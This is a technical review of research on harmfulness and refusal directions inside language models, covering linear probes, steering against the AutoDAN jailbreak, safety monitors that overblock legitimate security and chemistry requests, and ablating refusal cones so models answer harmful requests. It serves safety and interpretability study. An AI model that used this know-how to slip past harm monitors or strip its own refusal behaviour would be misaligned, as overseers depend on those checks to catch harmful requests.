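A second probe can succeed after the first probe's direction is removed, even when harmful and harmless activations differ along only one direction, because the first probe's weight vector need not point along that direction. The second probe's success therefore doesn't show that the model stores harmfulness in at least two places. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear probes do no better than a constant guess, on the usual training losses, exactly when the classes have the same average activation. Removing a probe's direction equalises the averages only if the probe points exactly along the difference in means.

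For instance, suppose the average harmful and harmless activations differ by (2, 1) and the first probe uses only the first coordinate. Removing the probe's direction leaves a difference of (0, 1), which a second probe can use. If a probe's direction is 30 degrees from the difference in means, removing that direction leaves half the length of the difference. Whether that is enough for a second probe depends on how much the activations vary along the remaining difference.

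Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, measured how large this effect can be. They tried to remove gender information from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. Removing one classifier's direction after another took 10 to 15 rounds before a linear classifier could no longer detect gender, whereas removing the difference in means took one round. The classifiers were support vector machines, whose direction depends mainly on the examples nearest the boundary between the classes, so it can miss much of the difference between the averages.

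The more informative test on language models is therefore to remove the difference in means and then train a new probe. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, did this on four small chat models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. When he summarised each prompt by the largest value of each coordinate across its tokens, the new probe's AUROC averaged 0.598 and was close to chance in two models. When he used the last token of the chat template instead, it averaged 0.780. Some signal survived, partly because equalising the averages on the training prompts does not equalise them on prompts from other datasets. But the drop is much larger than in Shah and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that their second probes mostly picked up parts of the same difference that the first probes had missed.

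Llorente-Saguer also found that his two ways of reading the activations, using the last token or the largest values, gave directions about 73 degrees apart in the same layer. Removing the last-token direction changed detection from the largest values by at most 0.02. In Llama 3.1, the directions for the 55 types of harm were only about 18 degrees apart. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but how a prompt is read may change the "harm direction" far more than the type of harm does.

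### Steering and ablation

Shah and colleagues also tested steering Llama 3.1 along the dominant direction as a defense against AutoDAN, an attack that improves a jailbreak prompt over many rounds by a procedure modelled on natural selection. On 200 harmful requests, steering reduced the attack's success rate from 0.94 to 0.50, a difference much too large to be chance, and the model kept most of its general ability. However, probes could distinguish steered activations from ordinary ones, more easily when the steering was stronger, so some of the protection may come from pushing the model into an unusual state.

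The result did not carry over to Qwen2, where AutoDAN succeeded every time with or without steering. Shah and colleagues suggest that Llama may have a stronger concept of harmfulness. Their probes give little support to this explanation, since they separated harmful from harmless prompts equally well in both models, even though steering affected behaviour only in Llama.

They also compared removing the dominant direction with removing the whole space spanned by the 55 directions. With the probes on Llama's residual stream, the share of safe answers on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, was 89% before any removal, 92% without the dominant direction and 94% without the whole space. In Qwen2 the figures were 92%, 92% and 94%. Both removals changed the number of safe answers by only a handful, and their effects were similar, as one would expect if the 55 directions nearly coincide.

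It's also odd that the answers became slightly safer. Zhao and colleagues found that subtracting the harmfulness direction made a model treat a request for a bomb as harmless. If Shah and colleagues had removed the signal Llama uses to recognise harm, the model should have refused less and given more harmful answers. The opposite result suggests that either the probes found something else or the model could still recognise harm without that signal.

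### What the probes could have learned

The first problem is the small number of prompts. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and in that many dimensions a linear probe can perfectly separate almost any set of up to 4,097 points, whatever their labels. A probe fitted to ten harmful and ten harmless prompts can therefore separate them by any consistent difference between the two sets, not just harmfulness.

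One such difference is wording. Bhardwaj and colleagues print one sample question for each of the 55 subcategories, and all 55 begin with "How can I". A probe that only distinguished such questions from Alpaca's general instructions would do well on all 55 types without representing harm, and the 55 directions would be nearly the same. The samples for religious intolerance, gender-based violence and terrorism share even more wording, since all three ask how to create a fake news story that portrays some group negatively.

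In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed that probes do rely on cues like these. They trained probes to separate harmful datasets from Alpaca, in models that included Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Accuracy was over 99% on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but on HarmBench it was 29% or 7.5%, depending on which harmful dataset they trained on. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets, with over 95% accuracy in most cases.

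They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request but keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Llama's probes still classified about 79% of the rewritten AdvBench requests as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless requests to change their structure as well, the probes classified 96% correctly. When asked directly whether prompts were safe, Llama classified 99.5% of HarmBench correctly, so the model can recognise harm even when a probe trained on its activations can't.

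Shah and colleagues' examples include similar errors. One probe gave a score of 0.92 to the word "weapon" in a sentence about a chef sharpening kitchen knives and other "cooking weapons", and another gave 0.83 to "client" in a sentence about a client's new puppy. The second probes' highest-scoring words were stranger, and for racial hate in layer 28 they included "thriller", "film" and "hardware". A probe trained on whole prompts may behave erratically on single words, but these lists are not evidence that the second probes found a more refined concept of hate.

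Some directions fitted against Alpaca avoid this failure. Llorente-Saguer noticed that every AdvBench request ended in a full stop while almost no Alpaca prompt ended in punctuation, and that difference alone separated the datasets almost perfectly. After he removed the punctuation, directions fitted on 100 prompts of each kind reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on HarmBench. They also ranked harmful requests above harmless ones with alarming vocabulary. A high AUROC is easier to reach than high accuracy, because AUROC ignores whether the threshold still fits the new dataset, but a direction based only on AdvBench's style would be unlikely to rank these prompts so well. So there is probably a general harm signal that a linear probe can read, even if many probes also pick up something else.

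Shah and colleagues' most secure result about kinds of harm is that the 55 directions are similar. This rules out reading them as 55 separate concepts, and the second probes don't change that, but it does not establish that Llama represents all harm with one signal. If a cue common to all the harmful questions is enough to separate weapons questions from Alpaca prompts, a probe trained only on that task doesn't need any signal specific to weapons. Such a signal could therefore exist without affecting the probe's direction. Maruyama and Pace, in *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, found a less unified geometry in OLMo 3, another open model. The steering result shows that the dominant direction can affect Llama's behaviour under one attack, whatever the direction represents. Testing whether it represents harm would require including harmless questions that also begin with "How can I" and concern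 the same subjects.

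## Harm categories through training and through the layers

The 55 nearly identical directions in Llama 3.1 came from a finished model and ten questions per type of harm. With only a finished model, it is hard to tell whether training produced the arrangement of its harm categories or whether it was there from the start. Maruyama and Pace used a hundred times as many prompts per category and followed one model, OLMo 3 7B, from random weights to finished chat model. They could do this because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

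*Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* (Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi, June 2026 version) concludes that the categories share a general component but never merge into one direction. The study's own checks make it doubtful that all of this structure is about harm.

### Seven categories at 39 checkpoints

According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the model is first trained on 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text. Two shorter stages complete the base model, one with 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and instructions, and then the other with 50 billion tokens that include long documents. The developers turn the base model into a chat model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example replies, followed by further training that includes learning from preferences between replies. Of the 39 checkpoints in the study, 28 come from the first stage, seven come from the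 next two, and the other four are the base model and its successive chat versions.

Pace and colleagues took their harmful prompts from the seven most common categories in BeaverTails: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. Self-harm and sexual content are not among them, and BeaverTails has no cyber category. The study therefore covers only two of the five recurring categories, hate and weapons, and its weapons prompts are mixed with drug prompts.

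For each category and checkpoint, they computed a difference in means between 1,000 harmful prompts and harmless Alpaca prompts. They always used layer 15 because a general harm direction had its highest AUROC there in the final chat model. That layer may not be the best one early in training, so a weak result at an early checkpoint could mean that the information was at another layer.

### One cluster and an outlier

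Drugs and weapons, financial crime, non-violent crime, and violence form a fairly tight cluster. Privacy is the clearest outlier, and hate speech and discrimination lie in between. Pace and colleagues compared every pair of categories at six checkpoints, from random weights to the final chat model, and the same pattern appears at all six.

They also compared each category with a general harm direction computed from equal numbers of prompts from all seven. Violence and non-violent crime were among the closest to it, discrimination was at an intermediate distance, hate speech was further away, and privacy was further still. These distances mostly follow from the clustering, because the general direction is roughly the average of the seven category directions and four of the seven are in the cluster. Suppose the directions have equal lengths, the four have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with one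 another, and every other pair has 0.5. Then each member of the cluster has a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the average, and each of the other three has 0.70. If the dataset had contained four kinds of privacy violation and one kind of violence, violence might have been far from the general direction instead.

Some of the clustering may also come from the labels. Ji and colleagues noted a correlation in BeaverTails between violence and non-violent unethical behaviour, the category that Pace and colleagues call non-violent crime. The violence category also covers incitement and detailed instructions for crimes that need no physical force, so both labels can apply to the same question-answer pair. This overlap would make their directions more similar in any model.

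A category's direction could be far from the general harm direction because the category has its own kind of harm signal or just because its topic is unusual. Park and colleagues tested this in other models by removing the general harm direction from each category's direction and adding what was left to harmless requests. The remainder for hate, harassment and violence had one of the largest effects on whether the models judged the requests harmful, while the remainder for privacy had only a small effect. If OLMo is similar, privacy may be an outlier mainly because of its subject matter, whereas hate speech may differ in something closer to harmfulness.

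### When the arrangement appears

The similarity between each category and general harm changes sharply over about the first 1,000 steps, then stays nearly flat for the rest of pretraining. Each step processes about 4 million tokens, so by step 1,000 the model has seen about 4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the first stage's total.

The model can do very little at that point. *How2Everything* (2026) tested OLMo 3 checkpoints on writing step-by-step procedures. They scored 4.1 at step 14,000 and 21.6 at step 1,413,814, the end of the first stage. An arrangement that settles long before the model can explain how to do things more likely reflects the prompts' words and topics than an understanding of what makes a request dangerous.

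The checkpoint at step 0 is stronger evidence for this. Its weights are random, so it has learned nothing about harm, yet the categories already show much of the later pattern. In a random network, an activation is little more than a random mixture of the prompt's tokens. If each token w has a random vector e(w), the direction for a category c is approximately

v(c) ≈ Σ [p(w, c) − p(w, harmless)] e(w)

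where p(w, c) is how often the token occurs in that category's prompts, p(w, harmless) is how often it occurs in the harmless ones, and the sum runs over all tokens. Because these random vectors are nearly perpendicular, two such directions are similar to the extent that the two categories use the same words more or less often than Alpaca does. If prompts about drugs and prompts about fraud both tend to ask how to avoid getting caught, their directions will align before any training.

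Pace and colleagues also suspect that shared wording or sentence structure explains the geometry at step 0. Requests that share words often share meaning, so a trained model might arrange the categories in the same way because of what the requests mean. Which explanation is right can't be determined from the geometry alone. The step-0 values work best as a baseline, with only later changes counted as learned.

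The pattern of pairwise similarities changes most between step 0 and step 100,000, the first two checkpoints compared. Since the similarities to general harm had mostly settled by step 1,000, much of this change may also have happened by then. After step 100,000, training mostly refines the existing pattern.

### What instruction tuning changes

The main later exception occurs during SFT, when privacy and hate speech move somewhat closer to general harm. The prompts contain the same words before and after SFT, so word frequencies can't explain the shift, and the model must have changed how it represents the prompts.

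SFT may have taught the model to group privacy violations and hate speech with other harmful requests. But chat models also learn to refuse during SFT. If layer 15 carries some of the refusal signal afterwards, every category direction would gain a similar component, bringing the outlying categories closer to the rest even if the harm signals didn't change. This is a serious alternative because Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions vary less between categories than harmfulness directions do.

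The directions also rotate during training. Pace and colleagues compared the general harm direction across checkpoints and found three groups within which it stayed highly similar: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining up to the base model, and the chat versions. The largest shift was from the base model to SFT. In an earlier draft, they treated this shift as probably real and were more cautious about the other boundaries, which might have reflected uneven gaps between checkpoints. In the June version, they are more cautious about the shift to SFT, arguing that the number of steps between the base model and the SFT checkpoint is unknown, whereas the other boundaries fall between evenly spaced checkpoints.

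The directions for all seven categories turn in nearly the same way during training, and the average harmless activation shifts at the same points. The arrangement of the categories can still be stable, because if training rotates the whole space, every direction changes but the angles between them stay the same. We can therefore learn little about harm in particular from most of the movement.

### High scores from an untrained model

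Pace and colleagues tested each direction on about 150 new prompts from its own category, mixed with new Alpaca prompts. The AUROC was above 0.9 even near initialisation. A model with random weights can't recognise harm, so that early score must come from other differences between the two datasets. Unlike Alpaca's prompts, BeaverTails questions come from conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into bad behaviour.

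After a language model rewrote the test prompts in different words but with the same meaning, the AUROC at early checkpoints fell to about 0.6 to 0.8 for some categories. That is still better than chance, so the rewriting left some cues in place. Scores were high again in the chat versions of the model.

Scores for violence and privacy hardly changed and were near the maximum even at initialisation. The earlier draft said these two categories recovered sooner than the rest and suggested that their meaning might be easier to capture. The June version instead suggests that a shortcut may remain, which is the better explanation because the model has learned no meaning at step 0. A shortcut might help explain why privacy is an outlier, but it isn't a full explanation, because violence has one too and sits in the main cluster.

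The most believable curve came from Wang and colleagues' prompt pairs, which match each harmful prompt with a harmless one of the same structure. On these pairs, the untrained model scored near chance, and the AUROC rose more steadily with training. When Pace and colleagues paraphrased the harmless prompts so that their sentence structure differed from that of the harmful ones, scores were again high early in training. Differences in sentence structure alone can therefore produce high scores. Other studies have gone further by matching harmless requests to harmful ones by topic.

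In a control that randomly assigned "safe" and "unsafe" labels to the training prompts 20 times, the average AUROC was 0.51, close to chance as expected, but individual runs varied much more at late checkpoints. By then the prompts fall into well-separated groups, so a small accidental imbalance in the labels can produce a direction that lines up with a real difference between the groups. This makes a single high score from a well-trained model weaker evidence than it appears.

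### Steering with directions from earlier checkpoints

Pace and colleagues also added directions from six checkpoints to the activations of the final chat model, at strengths from −2 to 2. A language model classified each reply as a refusal, an answer or incoherent. Half the test questions were harmful and half were harmless. Without steering, the chat model refused about 31% of all the questions.

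Directions from the earliest checkpoints mostly made the model produce incoherent text. This was partly because of their size, but even after rescaling they did not control refusal reliably. Directions worked modestly from step 100,000 onwards, although that was only about 7% of the way through the first stage of training. Directions from the chat versions worked much better, and even small positive strengths caused many more refusals.

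Adding harmfulness could make the model refuse almost everything, but subtracting it reduced refusals only modestly. Some asymmetry is unavoidable, since a refusal rate of 31% can rise by 69 points but fall by only 31. The reductions were small even given that limit, and Pace and colleagues infer that harmfulness is only one of the inputs to refusal.

They acknowledge that refusal rate is only a proxy for harmfulness, since Zhao and colleagues found that models encode the two separately. The stronger effect of the chat-version directions is especially ambiguous, because those directions come from a model that has learned to refuse and may contain some of its refusal signal. The reply inversion task could help separate harmfulness from refusal. The overall refusal rate also can't show whether a direction for one category affects requests in that category more than requests in other categories,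 so these tests don't establish whether the geometric differences affect behaviour.

### Self-harm in four small models

The OLMo study leaves out self-harm. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (July 2026), Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros asked whether a single direction captures self-harm and how that direction changes from layer to layer. They used four chat models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and read the activations at the last token of each text.

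The texts were social media posts, many by people in distress, rather than requests to a chatbot. The right response to such posts is usually support, so a model's signal for them may not be the one that leads it to refuse requests for self-harm instructions. One dataset, X-Sensitive, supplied 200 self-harm posts and 200 with no sensitive content. The other, SH-Detection, supplied 600, half of them about self-harm.

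To measure how well one direction works, they computed the difference in means, scored each post along it, and reported Cohen's d, which is the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by their typical spread. If the scores follow bell curves, d converts to an AUROC:

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The converted value can be compared directly with results from probes, which can use every dimension of the activations. The table shows the converted value and the probe's result at the layer where the probe did best.

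| Model | X-Sensitive: probe | X-Sensitive: one direction | SH-Detection: probe | SH-Detection: one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

In the Qwen and Llama models, a single direction does about as well as a full probe. This comparison may slightly favor the direction, because the probes were tested on posts left out of their training data, while the directions seem not to have been tested that way. In Gemma, the single direction loses much of the information on both datasets.

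Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros conclude that Gemma spreads its self-harm signal over many dimensions. That may be true, but two dimensions are enough to produce the same gap between the difference in means and a probe. Suppose the groups' averages differ by 1 in each of two coordinates, and the standard deviation within each group is 0.3 in the first coordinate and 5 in the second. The difference in means weights both coordinates equally, so noise from the second dominates the score and the AUROC is only 0.61. A probe that ignores the second coordinate reaches 0.99. Gemma's activations are very large, and a few large, noisy coordinates could have this effect.

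The difference between the datasets is bigger than most differences between models. X-Sensitive contains more figurative language, and the probes often missed self-harm posts that used metaphors or referred to news or pop culture. The probes' false alarms were mostly mental health advocacy, posts with content warnings and descriptions of someone else's crisis. These errors suggest the probes relied heavily on vocabulary, as Wang and colleagues found for harmful requests.

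### Does the self-harm signal form in the last layers?

The best probe was always at the last layer or the one before it, and the study concludes that self-harm information "crystallizes" at 93 to 97% of the network's depth. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because Llama 3.2 3B already had a strong signal halfway through the network. The single direction separated the SH-Detection posts best at layer 14 of 28, with a d of 2.20 compared with 2.08 at the probe's best layer. Later layers made the signal easier for a probe to use.

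The way the probes were trained may also favour late layers. Training used a fixed penalty on large weights, and the activations were not rescaled first. Activations tend to grow from layer to layer, and a probe can separate larger activations with smaller weights, so the penalty restricts probes less in late layers.

The direction changes considerably across the layers. Its average cosine similarity was 0.76 to 0.92 between adjacent layers, depending on the model and dataset, but only 0.14 to 0.38 between the first and last thirds of the network. The study calls these distant directions nearly orthogonal, but random directions in spaces this large typically have cosines within a few hundredths of zero, so some of the early direction survives. A monitor would still need a direction fitted at the layer where it operates, since one from an early layer would miss most of the signal in later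 layers.

This also means that OLMo's arrangement of categories at layer 15 may not hold at layer 5 or layer 30. If all the category directions rotate together from layer to layer, as they do during OLMo's training, the angles between them will stay about the same. If they rotate separately, two categories could share a direction in one layer and have different directions in another. X-Sensitive also has labels for sexual content and drugs, so repeating the layer comparison with those posts would test this directly.

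## Matched requests that separate harm from topic

Shah and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing*, and Pace and colleagues both computed category directions by contrasting harmful requests with everyday Alpaca prompts. A harmful question about weapons differs from an everyday prompt in both harmfulness and topic, so the resulting "weapons direction" may represent the topic. A model could have such a direction without representing any request as harmful.

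Suppose activations have three coordinates, for the topic of weapons, the topic of ethnic groups and harm. An everyday request is at (0, 0, 0), a harmful weapons request at (3, 0, 1) and a hateful request at (0, 3, 1). The directions from the everyday request to the two harmful ones have a cosine similarity of only 0.1, although their harm coordinates are the same. The dot product with the weapons direction is 10 for the harmful weapons request and 9 for a harmless one at (3, 0, 0). A monitor that used this dot product with a threshold of 5 would flag both a request for help building a bomb and a museum's question about antique rifles.

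If the baseline is a harmless request about weapons, the topic cancels and only (0, 0, 1) remains. The prompt pairs that Pace and colleagues used in OLMo 3 don't cancel the topic, because they keep the sentence but change what it is about, for example from "bomb" to "bread". Testing the objection requires pairing each harmful request with a legitimate one on the same topic.

### Legitimate requests on the same topic

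*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) uses 450 such pairs. One request might ask for help deploying malware, and the other for help analysing it during an authorised investigation. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled each one by hand. The main results come from 70 pairs, and the other 380 were used for replication.

Schwarz trained the probes without these pairs. For each of five models, he computed a direction as the difference in means between 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts. He set a threshold that caught about 95% of another 100 AdvBench requests, then applied the direction and threshold unchanged to the pairs. The broad test in the table used the remaining AdvBench requests and 250 questions from the XSTest benchmark that contain alarming words but are harmless.

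| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, 70 pairs | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94% | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94% | 69% |

The Llama probe blocked 69 of the 70 legitimate requests. On XSTest, the same thresholds blocked at most 1.2% of the harmless questions, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed the overblocking.

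Length may account for part of the difference. The probes use the largest value of each coordinate across a request's tokens, which can rise but not fall as tokens are added. Requests in the 70 pairs have 20 to 38 words, while XSTest has questions as short as "How can I kill a Python process?" Longer requests could therefore score higher whatever their topic. Length is less likely to explain the fall in AUROC on the pairs, because the harmful and legitimate requests there have similar lengths.

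### Good ordering, bad threshold

Within a pair, the harmful request usually scored higher than its twin. This was true of 83% of the pairs in Llama and 93% in three of the other models. A probe can order pairs this well and still have no usable threshold, as in this made-up example:

| Subject | Score of harmful request | Score of legitimate twin |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 9 | 7 |
| Fraud | 6 | 4 |
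| Harassment | 3 | 1 |

In all three pairs, the harmful request scores higher than its legitimate match. AUROC compares each harmful request with all three legitimate ones, and the harmful request scores higher in only six of those nine comparisons, which gives 0.67. A threshold of 2 catches every harmful request but blocks two of the three legitimate ones. A threshold of 5 makes one mistake of each kind, and a threshold of 8 blocks nothing legitimate but misses two harmful requests. The average of the two error rates is one third at all three thresholds.

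The real scores behave similarly. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the average error was still 23 to 33%. Logistic regression and two non-linear classifiers, trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, erred in the opposite direction. They blocked at most 21% of the legitimate requests but caught only 20 to 67% of the harmful ones.

One of Schwarz's checks suggests that separate thresholds for broad categories would help much less than in the made-up example, where thresholds for malware, fraud and harassment would solve the problem. He compared each harmful request with a randomly chosen legitimate one from the same category instead of with its own twin. In Llama, the share in the right order fell from 0.83 to 0.71, barely above the 0.70 for comparisons across all categories. Staying within a category raised the share by at most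 about 0.04 in any model. Most of the unwanted variation therefore seems to come from the specific subject or wording of each pair.

### Training on the pairs

Schwarz also trained new classifiers on the pairs, in Llama and the two 7-billion-parameter models. On held-out pairs, these classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995, with an average error of 4 to 11%. Classifiers trained on the 70 pairs reached an AUROC of 0.930 to 0.982 on two of the replication sets. The activations therefore contain enough information to distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same topic, but the broad probe makes poor use of it. In the three-coordinate example, a classifier trained on twins would give the topic coordinates no weight because they don't help tell the twins apart.

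A probe can also do well without training on twins. Schwarz fitted another set of directions to about 3,000 requests from 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, after rescaling the activations to give less weight to dimensions in which requests vary a lot within each class. Topic is likely to be one of those dimensions. In all three models, these directions scored the harmful request above its legitimate twin in all 70 pairs and had an AUROC of at least 0.945. With thresholds set without the pairs, they flagged 94 to 97% of the harmful requests and 16 to 26% of the legitimate ones.

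This large improvement suggests that much of the original failure came from a crude contrast between AdvBench and Alpaca. But the training data, the prompt format and the way of summarising tokens all changed together, so it isn't clear which helped. Schwarz also picked these methods for the threshold test after seeing that they ranked the pairs well.

### Classifiers that see only the text

A probe that separates matched requests may be detecting their wording. The legitimate requests are for work such as analysis, moderation or prevention, and the probe could learn the vocabulary of those tasks. One way to check is to train a second classifier on the text instead of the activations. Schwarz did this for his pairs. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (October 2026) did it for XSTest and for OR-Bench, which contains both toxic requests and harmless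 ones that sound harmful.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC, probes | AUROC, best text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench and Alpaca | Schwarz's 70 pairs | 0.70–0.86 | 0.57 |
| Schwarz's pairs | Held-out pairs | 0.98–0.995 | 0.955 |
| XSTest | Held-out XSTest groups | 0.88–0.93 | 0.73 |
| XSTest | OR-Bench | 0.67–0.84 | 0.64 |

The first row supports the broad probes. A text classifier trained on AdvBench and Alpaca performs close to chance on the pairs, so the probes must have learned something more general than those datasets' vocabulary. The second row weakens the case for the classifiers trained on twins, since simple word counts do nearly as well. In a separate analysis, Schwarz found that activation scores added nothing measurable to a text-only prediction. The twins also match less well in form than in topic. A language model judged the topic to be the same in 93% of cases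 but the form of the request in only 72%.

XSTest is harder for a text classifier because the same alarming words appear in safe and unsafe prompts. For example, the safe question about killing a Python process has unsafe counterparts such as "How can I kill a person?" The probes clearly outperform the classifier on XSTest, which shows that they use more than individual words. They could still be detecting topic rather than harm, because software and murder are different topics. The four models in this comparison were base models without chat training, so whatever the probes detected was present before the models learned to refuse.

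On OR-Bench the lead shrinks, to only 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless requests that sound harmful, compared with 0 to 3% of Alpaca prompts, so they apparently respond in part to how harmful a request sounds. The thresholds also did not carry over between datasets. One that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19 to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones, whereas Schwarz's thresholds failed by blocking too much.

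These failures fit the finding by Wang and colleagues that probes rely on phrasing and trigger words. Their probes were already 94 to 98% accurate on familiar data at the first layer, where the model has done very little processing. Probes did not reliably work better in larger models. In Llama 3.1 70B, they caught 13% or 0.5% of HarmBench, depending on the training data, and did worse than in the 8B version. In Qwen2.5, they caught 21% or 2.5% in the 72B version, compared with only 10.5% or 0.5% in the 7B version.

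Wang and colleagues' probes also flagged 40 to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, while Schwarz's flagged almost none of them. The two studies used different layers, tokens and thresholds, so neither figure is strong evidence of how the models themselves represent harm.

### Probes for a single domain

AI companies have a practical reason to solve this problem, because chemists and security researchers send them many legitimate requests that resemble attacks. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026), including co-authors at Anthropic, trained separate probes for biological and chemical weapons in three open models. For chemistry, they had a language model write a harmful request and a harmless one on related topics for each combination of a rule, a persona and a situation.

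They measured AUROC only over false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, the range that matters when most users are harmless. In Llama 3.1 8B, their chemistry probe scored 88% when the harmless examples were random chats and 68% when they were chats about chemistry. The biology probe scored 96% with ordinary chats as the harmless examples and 68% when every conversation in the test was about biology. A shared topic therefore still makes detection harder, even for a chemistry probe trained on related harmless requests. But the chemistry probe must detect more than topic, because it scored over 99% against exam questions, many of them about chemistry. Exam questions also look very different from the harmful requests, which makes the two easier to tell apart.

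The study attributes many false alarms to probes that react to a few high-scoring words. Its own probe averages the eight highest-scoring stretches of text, so one technical term counts for less. This improved detection, but long expert conversations full of technical terms still caused errors.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes similar work at Google DeepMind on cyber attacks. Its findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. The training data included harmless security requests that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Experts selected and labelled these requests. The probe the researchers chose for further experiments wrongly flagged 6.7% of such requests and 0.7% of ordinary prompts, and it missed 8.6% of short attack requests.

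Those error rates are far lower than the ones on Schwarz's pairs, although the data and models differ. Kramár and colleagues also deliberately accepted more errors on the lookalikes. When they set thresholds, they weighted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt 25 times as heavily as one on a harmless security request. When they prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the same requests, it wrongly flagged 14% of the lookalikes, so the distinction is also difficult for a full language model.

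Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5 divide cyber activity into four groups, according to IT Brief New Zealand: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Anthropic calls all security capabilities dual use. In an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, probes monitor three categories of cyber use, according to *Section 3*, an unofficial summary of that model's system card. A probe that recognised only the topic of cybersecurity could not tell such categories apart.

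### Transfer between categories

These results show that a probe can at least partly learn to separate harm from topic within one domain. They don't show whether it learns the same thing in each domain. A decisive test would train a probe on the pairs from one category and test it on the pairs from another, which would require harmless twins in every category.

Suppose a harmful weapons request differs from its twin by a vector h₁, and a hateful request differs from its twin by h₂. A probe that points along h₁ then separates the hate pair by

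gap = (h₁·h₂) / ‖h₁‖

If the vectors are the same, the weapons probe works as well on hate as a probe trained on hate would. It is useless on hate if the vectors are at right angles, because the gap is then zero.

A text-only classifier would need the same transfer tests, because legitimate requests in every category may use words such as "analyse" or "prevent". The tests would also need requests that the model wrongly answers or refuses, like those in Zhao and colleagues' study, so that a probe could not transfer just by detecting refusal.

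He et al. and Kramár et al. do not report such a test in their main results. He et al. tested the biology and chemistry probes within their own domains, and Kramár et al. concentrated on cyber attacks. Schwarz's 70 pairs cover ten request categories, but he did not train on one category and test on another, and seven pairs per category would be very few for that test.

The XSTest comparison comes closest. It held out one group of prompts at a time, and the probes beat the text classifier, which uses word or character counts, on all eight groups in all four models. Six groups are linguistic or contextual types, such as homonyms and figurative language, but the other two are discrimination and privacy. A probe trained without any prompts from the discrimination group therefore still beat the text classifier on that group. This is some evidence for a harm signal that extends across categories,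 though the text classifier is a weak baseline. A stronger test would compare the transferred probe with one trained on discrimination prompts.

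## Steering along the directions of different categories

A probe trained on other kinds of harm that also detects discrimination suggests that these kinds share a signal, but the model may not use it. Steering and ablation can test whether it does. If adding a hate direction made a model refuse hate speech but still answer questions about weapons, the difference between the hate and weapons directions would matter for its behaviour. If adding either direction made it refuse everything, the difference would matter much less.

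Most of these experiments count refusals, so they are better evidence about how different requests lead to refusal than about how the model recognises harm.

### Right angles do not guarantee independence

The 2024 refusal direction came from averaging activations. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead, adjusting vectors until they controlled refusal. They also searched for whole cones of such vectors. A cone contains every vector that one can make by adding up a few basis vectors with weights that are not negative:

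r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₖbₖ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

The basis vectors are at right angles to each other, so the search can't return several copies of one direction. To test a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 vectors from it, ablated each one and measured how often the model then answered harmful requests. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Larger Qwen 2.5 models supported cones with more dimensions, according to the project page, *The Geometry of Refusal in LLMs*.

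Finding five dimensions of refusal doesn't imply that a model represents five kinds of harm. Wollschläger and colleagues treat all the directions in a cone as versions of the same concept, and a single mechanism can produce several of them. Suppose a model refuses when the sum of two coordinates is above 3, and harmful requests have a value of 2 in each. Setting either coordinate to zero leaves a sum of 2, so the model answers. Each coordinate then seems to control refusal on its own, although refusal depends on their sum.

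Ablating one direction can also change how strongly the model represents another, even when the two are perpendicular. Suppose a request has a value of 2 along one direction and 1 along another, and a later layer adds the first value to the second, making it 3. Ablating the first direction before that layer leaves the second value at 1.

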